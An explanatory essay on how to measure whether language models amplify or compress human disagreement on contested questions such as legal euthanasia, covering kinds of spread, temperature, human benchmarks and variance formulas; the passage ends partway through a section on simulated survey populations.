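# When language models amplify disagreement on contested questions

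## What it means for a model to amplify disagreement

A question is contested when people in a stated group, such as American adults, give substantially different answers to it. A language model's answers also differ, depending on how one asks. The spread of a set of answers to one question is how much they differ from each other. A model amplifies disagreement when its answers spread more widely than people's do, and compresses it when they spread less. The same model can do both on one question, depending on how researchers collect its answers.

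Americans disagree, for example, about whether euthanasia should be legal. Yi reports in *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia* that 71 percent of Americans in a 2024 Gallup poll thought the law should let doctors end a patient's life painlessly when the patient and family request it. The other 29 percent disagreed or had no opinion. To get a comparable set of answers from language models, a researcher can repeat the prompt, reword it, tell the model to answer as different people, or put the same prompt to different models.

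### Four kinds of spread

Giving one model the same prompt many times produces run-to-run spread in its answers. The closest human counterpart is how much one person's answer shifts when an interviewer repeats a question. A single poll can't measure that shift, because a 71–29 split could come from people with firm views who disagree with each other or from people who all waver. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) drew on an experiment that could distinguish these two cases. Participants picked the color they most associated with a word, then picked again in a second block. One participant's two picks tended to be closer to each other than picks from different participants were, which suggests that people hold different associations rather than sharing a single fuzzy one.

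Researchers often compare how much a model's answers vary between runs with how much people disagree with each other. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) queried twelve models ten times on each of 50 clinical dilemmas and collected one answer per dilemma from each of 25 physicians. This comparison shows whether repeated runs of one model could stand in for a panel of physicians. It doesn't show whether the model is more consistent than a single physician, because no physician answered the same dilemma twice.

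Wording spread is the variation in a model's answers when a question is reworded, reformatted or translated. The human comparison is how one person answers all the versions. For paraphrases, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) collected such answers from 81 people in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* One pair of paraphrases was "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?"

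The versions have to mean the same thing, which is hard to ensure in questions about assisted dying. Gallup (2005) found that 75 percent of 516 adults would let doctors end a patient's life by painless means, while only 58 percent of 489 other adults would let doctors help a patient commit suicide. The two questions describe different acts, and different people answered them, so the 17-point gap may not be a wording effect. A model that approves of one act and rejects the other may be drawing a distinction that many people draw. Some terms are also associated with one side of the debate. Leppert (2026), in *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid*, notes that opponents now often use "physician-assisted suicide" while advocates speak of "death with dignity." Swapping those two phrases tests a model's sensitivity to political cues as well as to phrasing.

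A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a described person or as a member of a group. Researchers can use such prompts to simulate a group gap, the difference between the average answers of two groups, and compare it with the real one. Both gaps need to come from the same question, because the real gap can change with what is asked. In the 2024 poll, 79 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans favored legal euthanasia, a gap of 18 points. Leppert reports that when the Pew Research Center asked whether ending one's life with a doctor's help is morally wrong, 48 percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats said yes, a gap of 25 points. Researchers also need to compare the direction of the gaps, because a measure of size alone would miss a reversal. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that its personas reversed more of the group differences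 in a survey than they matched.

Between-model spread is the variation in answers when different models are given the same prompt. It corresponds to disagreement among individuals who each answer once. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* reports that GPT-4, Gemini and Llama-3 agreed at a rate of 63.9 percent on physician-assisted suicide and euthanasia, compared with 76.8 percent across medical ethics generally. The analogy with individuals is loose because a few companies make most of the widely used models, and those models are not a sample of any population.

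### From probabilities to an answer

Given a prompt, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. As Real Python explains, the software divides each logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so the probability of a token with logit *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If "yes" has a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent at a temperature of 1, "yes" rises to about 84 percent at 0.5 and falls to about 60 percent at 2. Near zero, the more likely token is almost always picked.

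Raising the temperature can do little to vary a model's answers when the model is almost certain of one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and it chose the same option in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the top two logits differed by more than 14, or odds above a million to one. Producing a 70–30 split would then take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

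When Jang and colleagues asked the same model for the percentages in a single reply, it described the 70–30 distribution correctly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes a model's behavior distribution, which reflects what it would answer, from its knowledge distribution, which is its stated estimate of how opinion divides. A good estimate of public opinion is not evidence that the model's own answers vary as the public's do.

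A study's settings determine what it can detect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models bills, court cases and survey questions at temperature zero to get stable answers. Their results show differences between topics and between models, but little about how much a model's answers vary between runs. Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical output, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Researchers may also be unable to choose the temperature on newer models. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Support for such parameters also differs among OpenAI's models, particularly newer reasoning models, according to its *Create chat completion* page.

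Free-text answers add another source of error because they have to be classified. Chandak and colleagues let the models answer in free text and used a second language model, called a judge model, to extract each recommendation. Their judge model matched a human reviewer on all 50 responses checked, but a less accurate one would add spread that didn't come from the tested model.

Training affects a model's answers as much as settings do. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question about euthanasia with an argument, a second question or the rest of an imaginary web page. Post-training uses example answers and preference or reward signals to turn it into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative texts, and training makes the model more likely to produce texts like those they ranked higher.

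A persona prompt adds text before the question without changing the trained model. Murthy and colleagues, for example, filled in a template with a race, gender, hometown, state, age and occupation. The added text changes the probabilities of the words that follow, based on what the model has learned about how such people write and how others write about them. For this reason, Aldahoul and colleagues describe a model as a family of response distributions, one for each role and set of instructions, rather than as having a single ideology.

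### Amplification and compression

A model amplifies disagreement when its answers show a larger spread than the same kind of spread in the human benchmark, the set of human answers chosen for comparison, and compresses disagreement when its spread is smaller. Suppose a model supports legal euthanasia in 95 percent of its answers as a Democrat and 40 percent of its answers as a Republican. That gap of 55 points is about three times the 18-point gap in Gallup's poll, so the model amplifies the party difference. Without a persona, the same model might answer yes every time and so vary less than a person whose answer sometimes changes, which is compression. Anyone who reports that a model amplifies disagreement therefore has to name the kind of spread and the benchmark.

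Some writers use "amplify" differently. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model in wide use "would amplify its particular values to patients at scale." This would be compression, because patients who all heard one model's view would get less varied advice than a range of doctors would give them.

It also matters whether the answers are variable, inconsistent or polarized. Variable answers change even when the prompt stays the same. For example, a model asked ten times whether euthanasia should be legal might answer yes six times and no four times. Inconsistent answers change with something that should make no difference, such as the language of the prompt. A model might always support legal euthanasia in English and always oppose it in German. Polarized answers cluster at the extremes, as when half of a set of simulated voters strongly favor legalization and the other half strongly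 oppose it.

A yes-or-no count cannot detect polarization. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about legalizing physician-assisted suicide; 15 percent were strongly in favor, 34 percent somewhat in favor, 17 percent somewhat opposed, 25 percent strongly opposed and 8 percent unsure. If 49 percent of simulated voters were strongly in favor, 42 percent strongly opposed and the rest unsure, they would match the poll's totals for and against, but none would be somewhat in favor or somewhat opposed, as 51 percent of the real voters were.

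Averaging across topics can hide strong positions. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. They found much the same among American voters, so this pattern is not in itself amplification.

### Why researchers expected models to shrink disagreement

Many researchers expected models to compress disagreement, for two reasons. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, blends the writing of many people, which suggests that a model would end up with a middle view. Post-training then favors answers that people approve of. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Artificial Hivemind* that the systems used to score answers tend to rely on a single consensus notion of quality, and they worry that people who keep reading similar output will come to think alike.

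A model trained to predict text should reproduce the mix of opinions in it rather than their average. If 70 percent of the relevant text favors legal euthanasia and 30 percent opposes it, the best prediction is a 70–30 mixture, not a lukewarm yes. Training on raters' approval is a stronger reason to expect uniform answers. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a yes and the rest prefer a no. A model that always answers yes satisfies 60 percent of them, while a model that answers yes 60 percent of the time satisfies only 52 percent on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training on approval therefore pushes toward the constant answer, and experiments that repeat one prompt mostly find less variety than people show.

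A model that answers one prompt the same way every time may still answer the next prompt differently. A change in wording can move a model from a certain yes to a certain no, but a model that starts at even odds can move only half as far. Moore and colleagues found that the post-trained version of Llama 3 was about 60 percent more inconsistent than its base version across related questions on a topic, and euthanasia was among the least consistent topics. That result is limited because related questions may deserve different answers. For example, a person can object to euthanasia morally and still want it legal. The measure also compares probabilities, so a base model that stays near even odds on every question scores as consistent.

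Compression can cause amplification when a model answers as personas. If the model answers yes for every Democratic persona and no for every Republican persona, disagreement within each party disappears and the gap between the parties reaches 100 percentage points.

Models that each answer consistently can still disagree with one another, since developers train on different text and reward different answers. *MillStone* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B took one stance on sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, in 100 percent of its answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash took the same stance in 2.2 percent. On nonpolitical questions, models can agree more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a fruit. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models'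 replies, compared with 36 percent of people's first responses.

### Who needs the measurement

Survey researchers have the most direct interest, because some now use persona prompts in place of respondents. The method treats each call to the model as a separate draw from a population. If nearly all the calls return the same answer, a thousand of them provide far less information than a thousand interviews, although the usual formula would give both the same margin of error. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested six models, including GPT-6-sol, and found that their personas' answers differed from the survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points on average across its questions.

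Content moderators apply written rules to posts, and people often disagree about whether a given post is hateful or merely rude. A platform that hands these decisions to a model most needs to know how much they vary with the wording of the rule. Otherwise, an editor who tidies a sentence in the rule may unknowingly change which posts stay up.

Developers can use large disagreements between models to find passages that are vague or contradict each other in their model specifications, the written statements of how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in the scenarios where the models disagreed most.

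Safety evaluators need to know whether a result would hold if they reran the model or rephrased the question. They also need to distinguish variation in a model's answers from the effect of those answers on users. In a randomized experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward its position. That shift came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. The experiment detected no persuasive effect when the models had no such instructions.

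## Choosing the human benchmark and measuring the spread

Suppose a poll asks 100 people a question once each and 60 answer yes, while a model answers yes in all of 100 runs. This doesn't show that the model is more consistent than people are, because we don't know how often each person would change their answer if asked again.

### Disagreement is not inconsistency

Comparing one model's inconsistency with a population's disagreement is a category error. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), for example, people and a model rated ability in response to sentences with words such as "only" and "even." With "only," the model gave the highest possible rating every time, even at a temperature of 1. Varying the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the items barely changed its answers. The paper attributes differences between the model's runs to noise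 around a single judgment, and differences between people to real differences in how they interpret the sentences.

The same error can hide amplification. If the model had said yes in 60 runs and no in 40, it would have matched the public's split. But a person who changed answers that often would seem to have no settled view. The model would therefore show no amplification compared with the population, but a lot compared with a typical person, who mostly repeats the same answer.

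Comparing repeated runs with a population makes sense when someone proposes to use the runs in place of a sample of people, as in Chandak and colleagues' comparison with a panel of physicians.

### Surveys, annotators and experts

Which people to compare the model with depends on the claim. For a claim about the public, the natural benchmark is a survey of a representative sample that uses the same wording and answer options the model receives. The Cooperative Election Study, a survey of American voters, had 60,000 respondents in both 2022 and 2024, so chance has little effect on its overall percentages.

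Even a good survey measures some things much more reliably than others. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split the respondents to one survey into random halves 1,000 times and compared how the two halves ranked the questions. The rankings correlated at 0.98 when based on the average answer, but at only 0.35 when based on the difference between ideological groups.

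The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), estimates the reliability of the full sample from the correlation *r* between its halves. For ideological differences, the estimated reliability is about 0.52. Its square root, 0.72, is roughly the highest correlation with the survey that a perfect prediction could reach, so a model that scored 0.5 would reach about 70% of the limit.

For a model that classifies text, the benchmark is usually a group of annotators who label the same texts under the same written rules. Their disagreement has several causes. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with three PhD students as annotators. The students' agreement ranged from excellent on negative campaigning to no better than chance on emotive rhetoric. On one task with poor agreement, much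 of the disagreement came from the rules. After the researchers rewrote them with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some disagreement is error. *VariErr NLI* (2024) studied annotators who judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Their agreement, on the same kind of scale, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after they reviewed their own labels and threw out the ones they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after they reviewed each other's. A model compared with the first set of labels might seem to compress disagreement when it was only making fewer mistakes. But peer review may also remove unusual but defensible readings, so the last figure isn't necessarily the best benchmark.

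The choice of annotators matters too. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the PhD students less than recent models did. Subject specialists labeled some of the texts from two of the studies, and the researchers found no systematic sign that the specialists disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other. Experts are the obvious benchmark for a model meant to do an expert's job, but their disagreement is a poor guide to the public's, because training can resolve some disagreements and create others.

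Many studies that use language models in place of human respondents never compare the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 52 such empirical papers in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. By their criteria, 35 of the papers checked only whether the model's average answers matched people's. A model could pass that test however much or little its answers varied.

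### The noise in human answers

People don't always give the same answer twice either. Ahn and colleagues analyzed a panel of about 2,000 Americans who answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. For each question, they subtracted the average answer from each person's answer. About 61 percent of the variance in these deviations was stable from one occasion to the next, and the other 39 percent was noise.

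A survey that asks each question once can't separate lasting disagreement from temporary changes in people's answers, so it overstates the lasting part. If simulated respondents never changed their minds, but their answers varied exactly as much as the panel's did on one occasion, their lasting disagreement would have about 1.6 times the variance of the real people's (1/0.612). The simulation would match the panel's total variance and still amplify lasting disagreement.

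The size of the noise depends on the questions and on how one measures it. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), which used data from the same panel, puts people's average test–retest accuracy at 0.82 over 68 questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses 0.78, pooled from published studies, for the share of variance that lies between people rather than within them. If a model's simulated respondents had a share of 0.7, they would be steadier than people by Ahn and colleagues' estimate but less steady by the pooled figure. Retest data on the same questions are a safer benchmark than a general figure.

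The time between the two interviews also matters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated respondents with people who answered again after ten days in one survey and after two years in another. Some people do change their minds in two years. Retests therefore understate how reliably people report the opinions they hold at a given moment, and a model may appear steadier than people partly because their opinions had time to change.

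Bang and colleagues also compared two separate samples of humans, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in one sample was 0.98 to 1.09 times the gap in the other, so a model with a ratio of 1.05 would give no evidence of amplification. The models' ratios were well above that range, at 1.39 to 2.23.

### One set of models, several verdicts

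Aldahoul and colleagues show how much can depend on the benchmark. They compared 43 models with voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, and measured how far each mixed liberal and conservative positions. They call this ideological inconsistency, although someone can support both gun control and tighter borders without contradiction. The measure captures spread across issues rather than across answers to one question.

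For the voter comparison, they coded each answer to 46 survey questions as +1 if it was conservative and −1 if it was liberal, and took the variance. If a share *p* of someone's answers fall on that person's more common side, the variance is *v* = 4*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for the share gives

*p* = (1 + √(1 − *v*))/2.

A variance of 0 means that all the answers are on one side, and a variance of 1 means an even mix. The formula turns their results into shares:

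| Questions | Who answered | Variance | Share on the more common side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Models (average) | 0.60 | 82% |
| Survey | Strong partisans (average) | 0.61 | 81% |
| Survey | Median voter | 0.79 | 73% |
| Bills in Congress | Models (median) | 0.66 | 79% |
| Bills in Congress | Legislators (median) | 0.19 | 95% |
| Supreme Court cases | Models (median) | 0.99 | 55% |
| Supreme Court cases | Justices (median) | 0.30 | 92% |

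Whether models look unusually consistent or ordinary depends on which voters they are compared with. The survey rows show this most clearly, because all three use the same questions and coding. Models mix their positions less than the median voter does and about as much as strong partisans do. According to the paper's introduction, most models cluster around the median voter, but these averages place them with the partisans.

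The same models look less consistent than legislators and justices. A typical legislator voted with the majority of their own party 95 percent of the time, while a typical model sided with one party on 79 percent of bills. On court cases, the typical model was close to an even split.

However, these comparisons differed in more than the benchmark. The questions changed, and so did the role the models had to answer in, which was a voter, a member of the House or a justice. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious. Legislators know who sponsored a bill and how their party leaders want them to vote, but the models had only a description.

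Officials and models were also coded differently. Officials got +1 for voting with the majority of their own party or coalition and −1 for breaking with it, while models got +1 for matching the Republican majority and −1 for matching the Democratic one. This could matter a lot if both parties' majorities supported some of the bills. Suppose they both supported 40 percent of the bills and opposed each other on the rest. A Democrat who never breaks with the party would have a variance of 0 under the officials' coding, but 0.96 if coded +1 for each match with the Republican majority and −1 otherwise. Some of the contrast between models and officials may come from this difference in coding, so the table's lower rows are weaker evidence than they seem.

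### Formulas for spread

In the formulas below, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that fall in category *i*, and Σ means a sum over all categories.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)², where *x*ᵢ is the number assigned to answer *i* and *μ* is the mean | Distance from the average answer |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ | Unpredictability of an answer, in bits |
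| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ² | Chance that two answers drawn at random differ |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2 | Difference between two sets of answers, with shares *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ |
| Standardized group gap | (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation within groups | Distance between two groups, relative to disagreement inside them |
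| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance | Agreement between several coders over many items |

For a yes-or-no question with yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A 60–40 split has a variance of 0.24, a Gini impurity of 0.48 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. Gini impurity is always twice the variance for such questions, and all three measures rank them in the same order. Aldahoul and colleagues code answers as +1 and −1, which makes every variance four times as large, so theirs can reach 1. Variances from two studies are comparable only if both studies number the answers the same way.

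Entropy and Gini impurity don't require the answer options to have numeric values, so they also suit questions whose options have no order, such as which of five issues matters most. Nakamura and colleagues used Gini impurity to measure disagreement among 13 models about how to label a text. On the tasks where the human coders were more reliable, Gini impurity averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed.

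When the options do have an order, variance and entropy can move in opposite directions. The Napolitan News Service poll on physician-assisted suicide had four levels of support, from strongly in favor to strongly opposed. Numbering them 4 to 1 and leaving out unsure voters gives a variance of 1.12 and an entropy of 1.92 bits. If simulated voters matched the totals for and against but all felt strongly, the variance would double to 2.24 because the answers would be farther apart, while the entropy would fall to 1.00 bit because only two of the four options would be used. A claim about polarization should therefore be based on the variance, or better still the full distribution.

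The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, not how spread out each one is. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Suppose people favor a policy by 71 to 29. A model that always answers yes has a divergence of 0.16 from them, and a model whose answers are 71 to 29 against the policy has a divergence of 0.13. The first model compresses disagreement completely, while the second has the same spread as people do but favors the other side. A large divergence between a model and a survey is therefore not evidence that the model amplifies or compresses disagreement.

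The divergence can measure spread when applied to a model's own answers under different conditions. Moore and colleagues did this for paraphrases and translations. They found a central distribution that was as close as possible to all of a model's answer distributions, then averaged the divergences from it. They give a maximum of about 0.46 for a question with two answers, which a model reaches by flipping completely between them. The formula in the table would give such a model 0.31. The figures differ because the 0.46 was calculated with natural logarithms and then square-rooted, as some software does by default. Two published divergences are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base and either both take the square root or both omit it.

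A group gap in percentage points is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how much the members of each group disagree among themselves. Dividing the gap by the within-group standard deviation takes this into account. Gallup's 18-point party gap on euthanasia is 0.40 standard deviations. The invented model described earlier, with 95 percent support when answering as a Democrat and 40 percent when answering as a Republican, has a gap of 1.45 standard deviations. That is 3.6 times the human gap, compared with 3.1 times in percentage points.

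The standardized gap can grow because the groups move apart or because each group becomes more uniform, so it is best to report both the gap between groups and the spread within them. In one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, the party gap for GPT-6.1-Sol was 2.23 times the human gap, and the standard deviation within parties was 0.41 times the human one. The standardized gap was therefore more than five times the human one, but that figure alone doesn't show that both the wider gap and the smaller spread contributed. If every simulated member of each party gives the same answer, the standard deviation within parties is zero and the standardized gap is undefined.

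Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It can also be negative, as in the emotive rhetoric task (−0.02). A researcher can measure a model's run-to-run spread over a whole questionnaire by treating each run as a coder. Alpha is useless for a single question, because it compares disagreement about each item with the variety of answers across all the items.

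Rare labels make alpha hard to interpret. Suppose two moderators each mark 5 of 100 posts as hateful, and they agree on 2 of those. They give the same label to 94 posts, but alpha is only 0.37, because two people who both answer "not hateful" almost every time would agree on most posts by chance. If each had marked half the posts and they still agreed on 94, alpha would be 0.88. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14 percent of labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85 percent on all four, but alpha was below 0.45. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures, discusses this problem and the effect of missing labels. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreements along with the coefficient.

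### Dividing the variance by source

The law of total variance splits a variance exactly into parts that come from different sources. If a model answers several wordings of a question, several times each, then

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance of the wordings' averages.

If *X* is the answer and *W* is the wording, then Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *W*)] + Var(E[*X* | *W*]), where E means an average. The first term is run-to-run variance, and the second is wording variance.

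In an invented example, people split 60–40 on a question, a variance of 0.24. A researcher writes ten versions of the question, and a model always says yes to five of them and always says no to the other five. The run-to-run variance is therefore 0. The averages for the wordings are five ones and five zeros, so the wording variance is 0.25, and the total is also 0.25.

Three researchers could report three different results from this model. The first repeats a single wording, finds no variation and reports compression. The second pools all the answers, compares the model's variance of 0.25 with the human variance of 0.24, and reports that the model reproduces human disagreement almost perfectly. Only the third makes a valid comparison, by asking each person all ten versions and comparing the variance within each person with the model's variance across wordings. If 60 people always say yes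 and 40 always say no, the variance within each person is 0, and all of the human variance lies between people. The model's variance of 0.25 across wordings is then all amplification.

The law works for any way of grouping answers. Grouping them by person separates disagreement between people from each person's inconsistency. Bang and colleagues use this grouping to measure the reliability of simulated respondents, which they calculate as the variance between respondents divided by the total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) groups a model's scores by question. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the law twice to separate the variance due to the question, the wording and the run.

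*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) shows why run-to-run variation should be measured separately. It collected 12,000 responses to requests for new uses for plastic bottles. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 11 to 34 percent of the total variance. A researcher with one response per prompt could easily mistake these differences for an effect of the prompt. Opinions on euthanasia may vary quite differently from ideas about bottles, so the percentages may not apply to them.

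Too few runs will exaggerate the wording variance. Suppose a model answers yes half the time to every wording, so that wording has no effect. With five runs per wording, some wordings may get four yeses and others one by chance. The averages will have an expected variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05, all of it noise. In general, the excess is the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs, which can be estimated and subtracted. With a single run per wording, the two sources of variance can't be separated, so *Brittlebench* treats its wording component as an upper limit in that case.

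Repeated runs are less necessary when a model's probabilities are available. Bang and colleagues read the probability of each answer option directly from two open models. If the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question is 0.9, the run-to-run variance can be calculated as 0.09 without any sampling. The interface they used for their third model, GPT-6.1-Sol, didn't provide probabilities, so they had to rely on its answers.

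Estimates of spread from different sources can be combined into a total only if they come from one design. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates run-to-run spread from ten runs of one standard wording, wording spread from 30 versions at temperature zero, and between-model spread from the differences between models' average answers. Each estimate is useful, but they come from different settings, so they can't be combined this way. They are also standard deviations, which can't be added directly. For example, independent sources with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 produce a combined standard deviation of 0.5.

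Splitting the variance also assumes that all the wordings are versions of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires versions of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Otherwise the "wording variance" will include real differences between opinions. The paper also separates sources of variance that researchers sample at random, such as wordings, from those they fix, such as the temperature or the model. Averaging over more wordings reduces the uncertainty that wording causes, but it doesn't show what would have happened at another temperature.

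### The ceiling on yes-or-no questions

The variance of a yes-or-no answer, *p*(1 − *p*), reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the answers split evenly. So if people split 50–50 on a question, no model can have a larger total variance on it.

Other splits leave some room for amplification, but often very little. If people split 60–40, a model's total variance can be at most 1.04 times theirs. The limit is 1.21 times for the 71–29 split on legal euthanasia and 2.8 times for a 90–10 split. The more evenly a question divides people, the harder it is for this comparison to detect amplification. Compression has no such limit, since a model's variance can always fall to zero. A researcher who averages the ratio over many evenly split yes-or-no questions will therefore tend to find compression even if the models' answers are highly erratic.

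The ceiling limits the total variance, but a model can still amplify the parts that make it up. On a question that splits people 50–50, one person's answers to different wordings might have a variance of only 0.02. A model's variance across wordings could be more than twelve times as large before reaching the ceiling of 0.25. Gaps between groups can also grow. If 59 percent of one party and 41 percent of the other say yes, simulated members of the two parties could be 100 points apart while the overall split stayed at 50–50.

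Questions with graded answers also leave more room for a model's total variance to exceed the human variance. If people's answers are spread evenly across a seven-point scale, their variance is 4. The maximum is 9, with half the answers at each end, so a model could have up to 2.25 times the human variance. A graded scale also distinguishes moderate answers from extreme ones, which a yes-or-no question can't.

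## Asking one model the same question many times

Researchers who give one model the same prompt repeatedly and count its answers usually find compression.

### Running the test

The prompt must be identical in every run, including the order of the answer options. Each run must start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The researcher should report the model version, the temperature and the number of runs. They should also compare the share of runs that gave each answer with the share of people who chose it.

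Detecting rarer answers takes more runs. Suppose all ten of a model's answers support legal euthanasia. If its answers followed Gallup's 71–29 split, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time (0.71¹⁰), so ten runs are already good evidence of compression. But they don't reliably show whether the model ever opposes legalization. If 5 percent of its answers did, there would be a 60 percent chance of seeing no opposition in ten runs, and an 8 percent chance in 50.

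### Fifty runs, one answer

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 20 questions from Pew surveys, each with a five-point answer scale, under five personas at a temperature of 1.0. They ran each of the 100 combinations of question and persona 50 times. The model gave the same answer every time in 57 combinations, and its most common answer made up more than 90 percent of the runs in 80 of them.

Each persona consisted of a race, sex, age, education, income and party. That description can fit many real people, and they won't all agree. When such personas replace survey respondents, those people are the right benchmark, and a model that always gives one answer is clearly less varied than they are.

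GPT-4o behaved much the same when no opinion was involved. It answered 42 in 78 percent of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. When told to pick 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it picked 1 every time.

Other models differed considerably on these artificial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 as its random number in every call, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11 percent of calls. When the prompt asked for two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77 percent of calls, compared with 100 percent for GPT-4o. But with three options at 50, 30 and 20 percent, GPT-5.4 gave the same option in almost 95 percent of calls. Researchers therefore have to measure run-to-run spread separately for each model and type of question.

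### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

GPT-4o could describe a 70–30 split in one reply but couldn't sample from it by giving one answer per call. Jang and colleagues measured the error of both methods, describing and sampling, with the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* in the two distributions. This is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. Over 100 Pew questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas were 0.46 away from the survey results on average. GPT-4o's own description of how the public would answer was 0.22 away. Drawing the personas from each question's actual respondents didn't help (0.48).

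Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this distance isn't a measure of spread, so the evidence of compression comes from the repeated runs.

One experiment shows why an accurate description doesn't lead to accurate sampling. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw a random number between 0 and 1, then choose option A if the number was below 0.7 and option B otherwise. The procedure is sound, and the model applied it correctly, but all the numbers it drew over 200 calls were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it never chose option B. Other corrections, such as naming the bias or showing the model 20 example draws, did little better.

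Asking for 20 draws in a single reply produced the right proportions. However, the lists from ten separate calls had almost the same order, and for coin flips the model tended to alternate heads and tails. Independent draws wouldn't do that, so the list is another description of the distribution. When asked for a list of one, the model went back to repeating a single answer. A researcher who measures spread within the 20-draw lists will overestimate how much answers vary from one user to the next.

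The better method depends on the purpose. For estimating public opinion, GPT-4o's description was more accurate than repeated runs, even on the 25 questions it described worst (0.34 against 0.49), though nobody can check its accuracy for a population that has no survey data. Predicting what users will be told requires repeated runs.

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona text from call to call, which cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Raising the temperature to 1.5 cut it by less than 0.02 on a subset of the questions. The variety gained by changing the prompt comes from differences between versions, so the answers to any one version may be as uniform as before.

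### Simulated populations

Compression also appears when researchers pool the answers of many personas. Bang and colleagues describe too little variance as a consistent finding of earlier work on simulated respondents, and Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found the same in a large test with a newer model, reported in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They used data from 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They gave GPT-5.4 a persona with 14 characteristics for each person and collected 30 sets of answers to 27 questions, at a temperature of 1.0.

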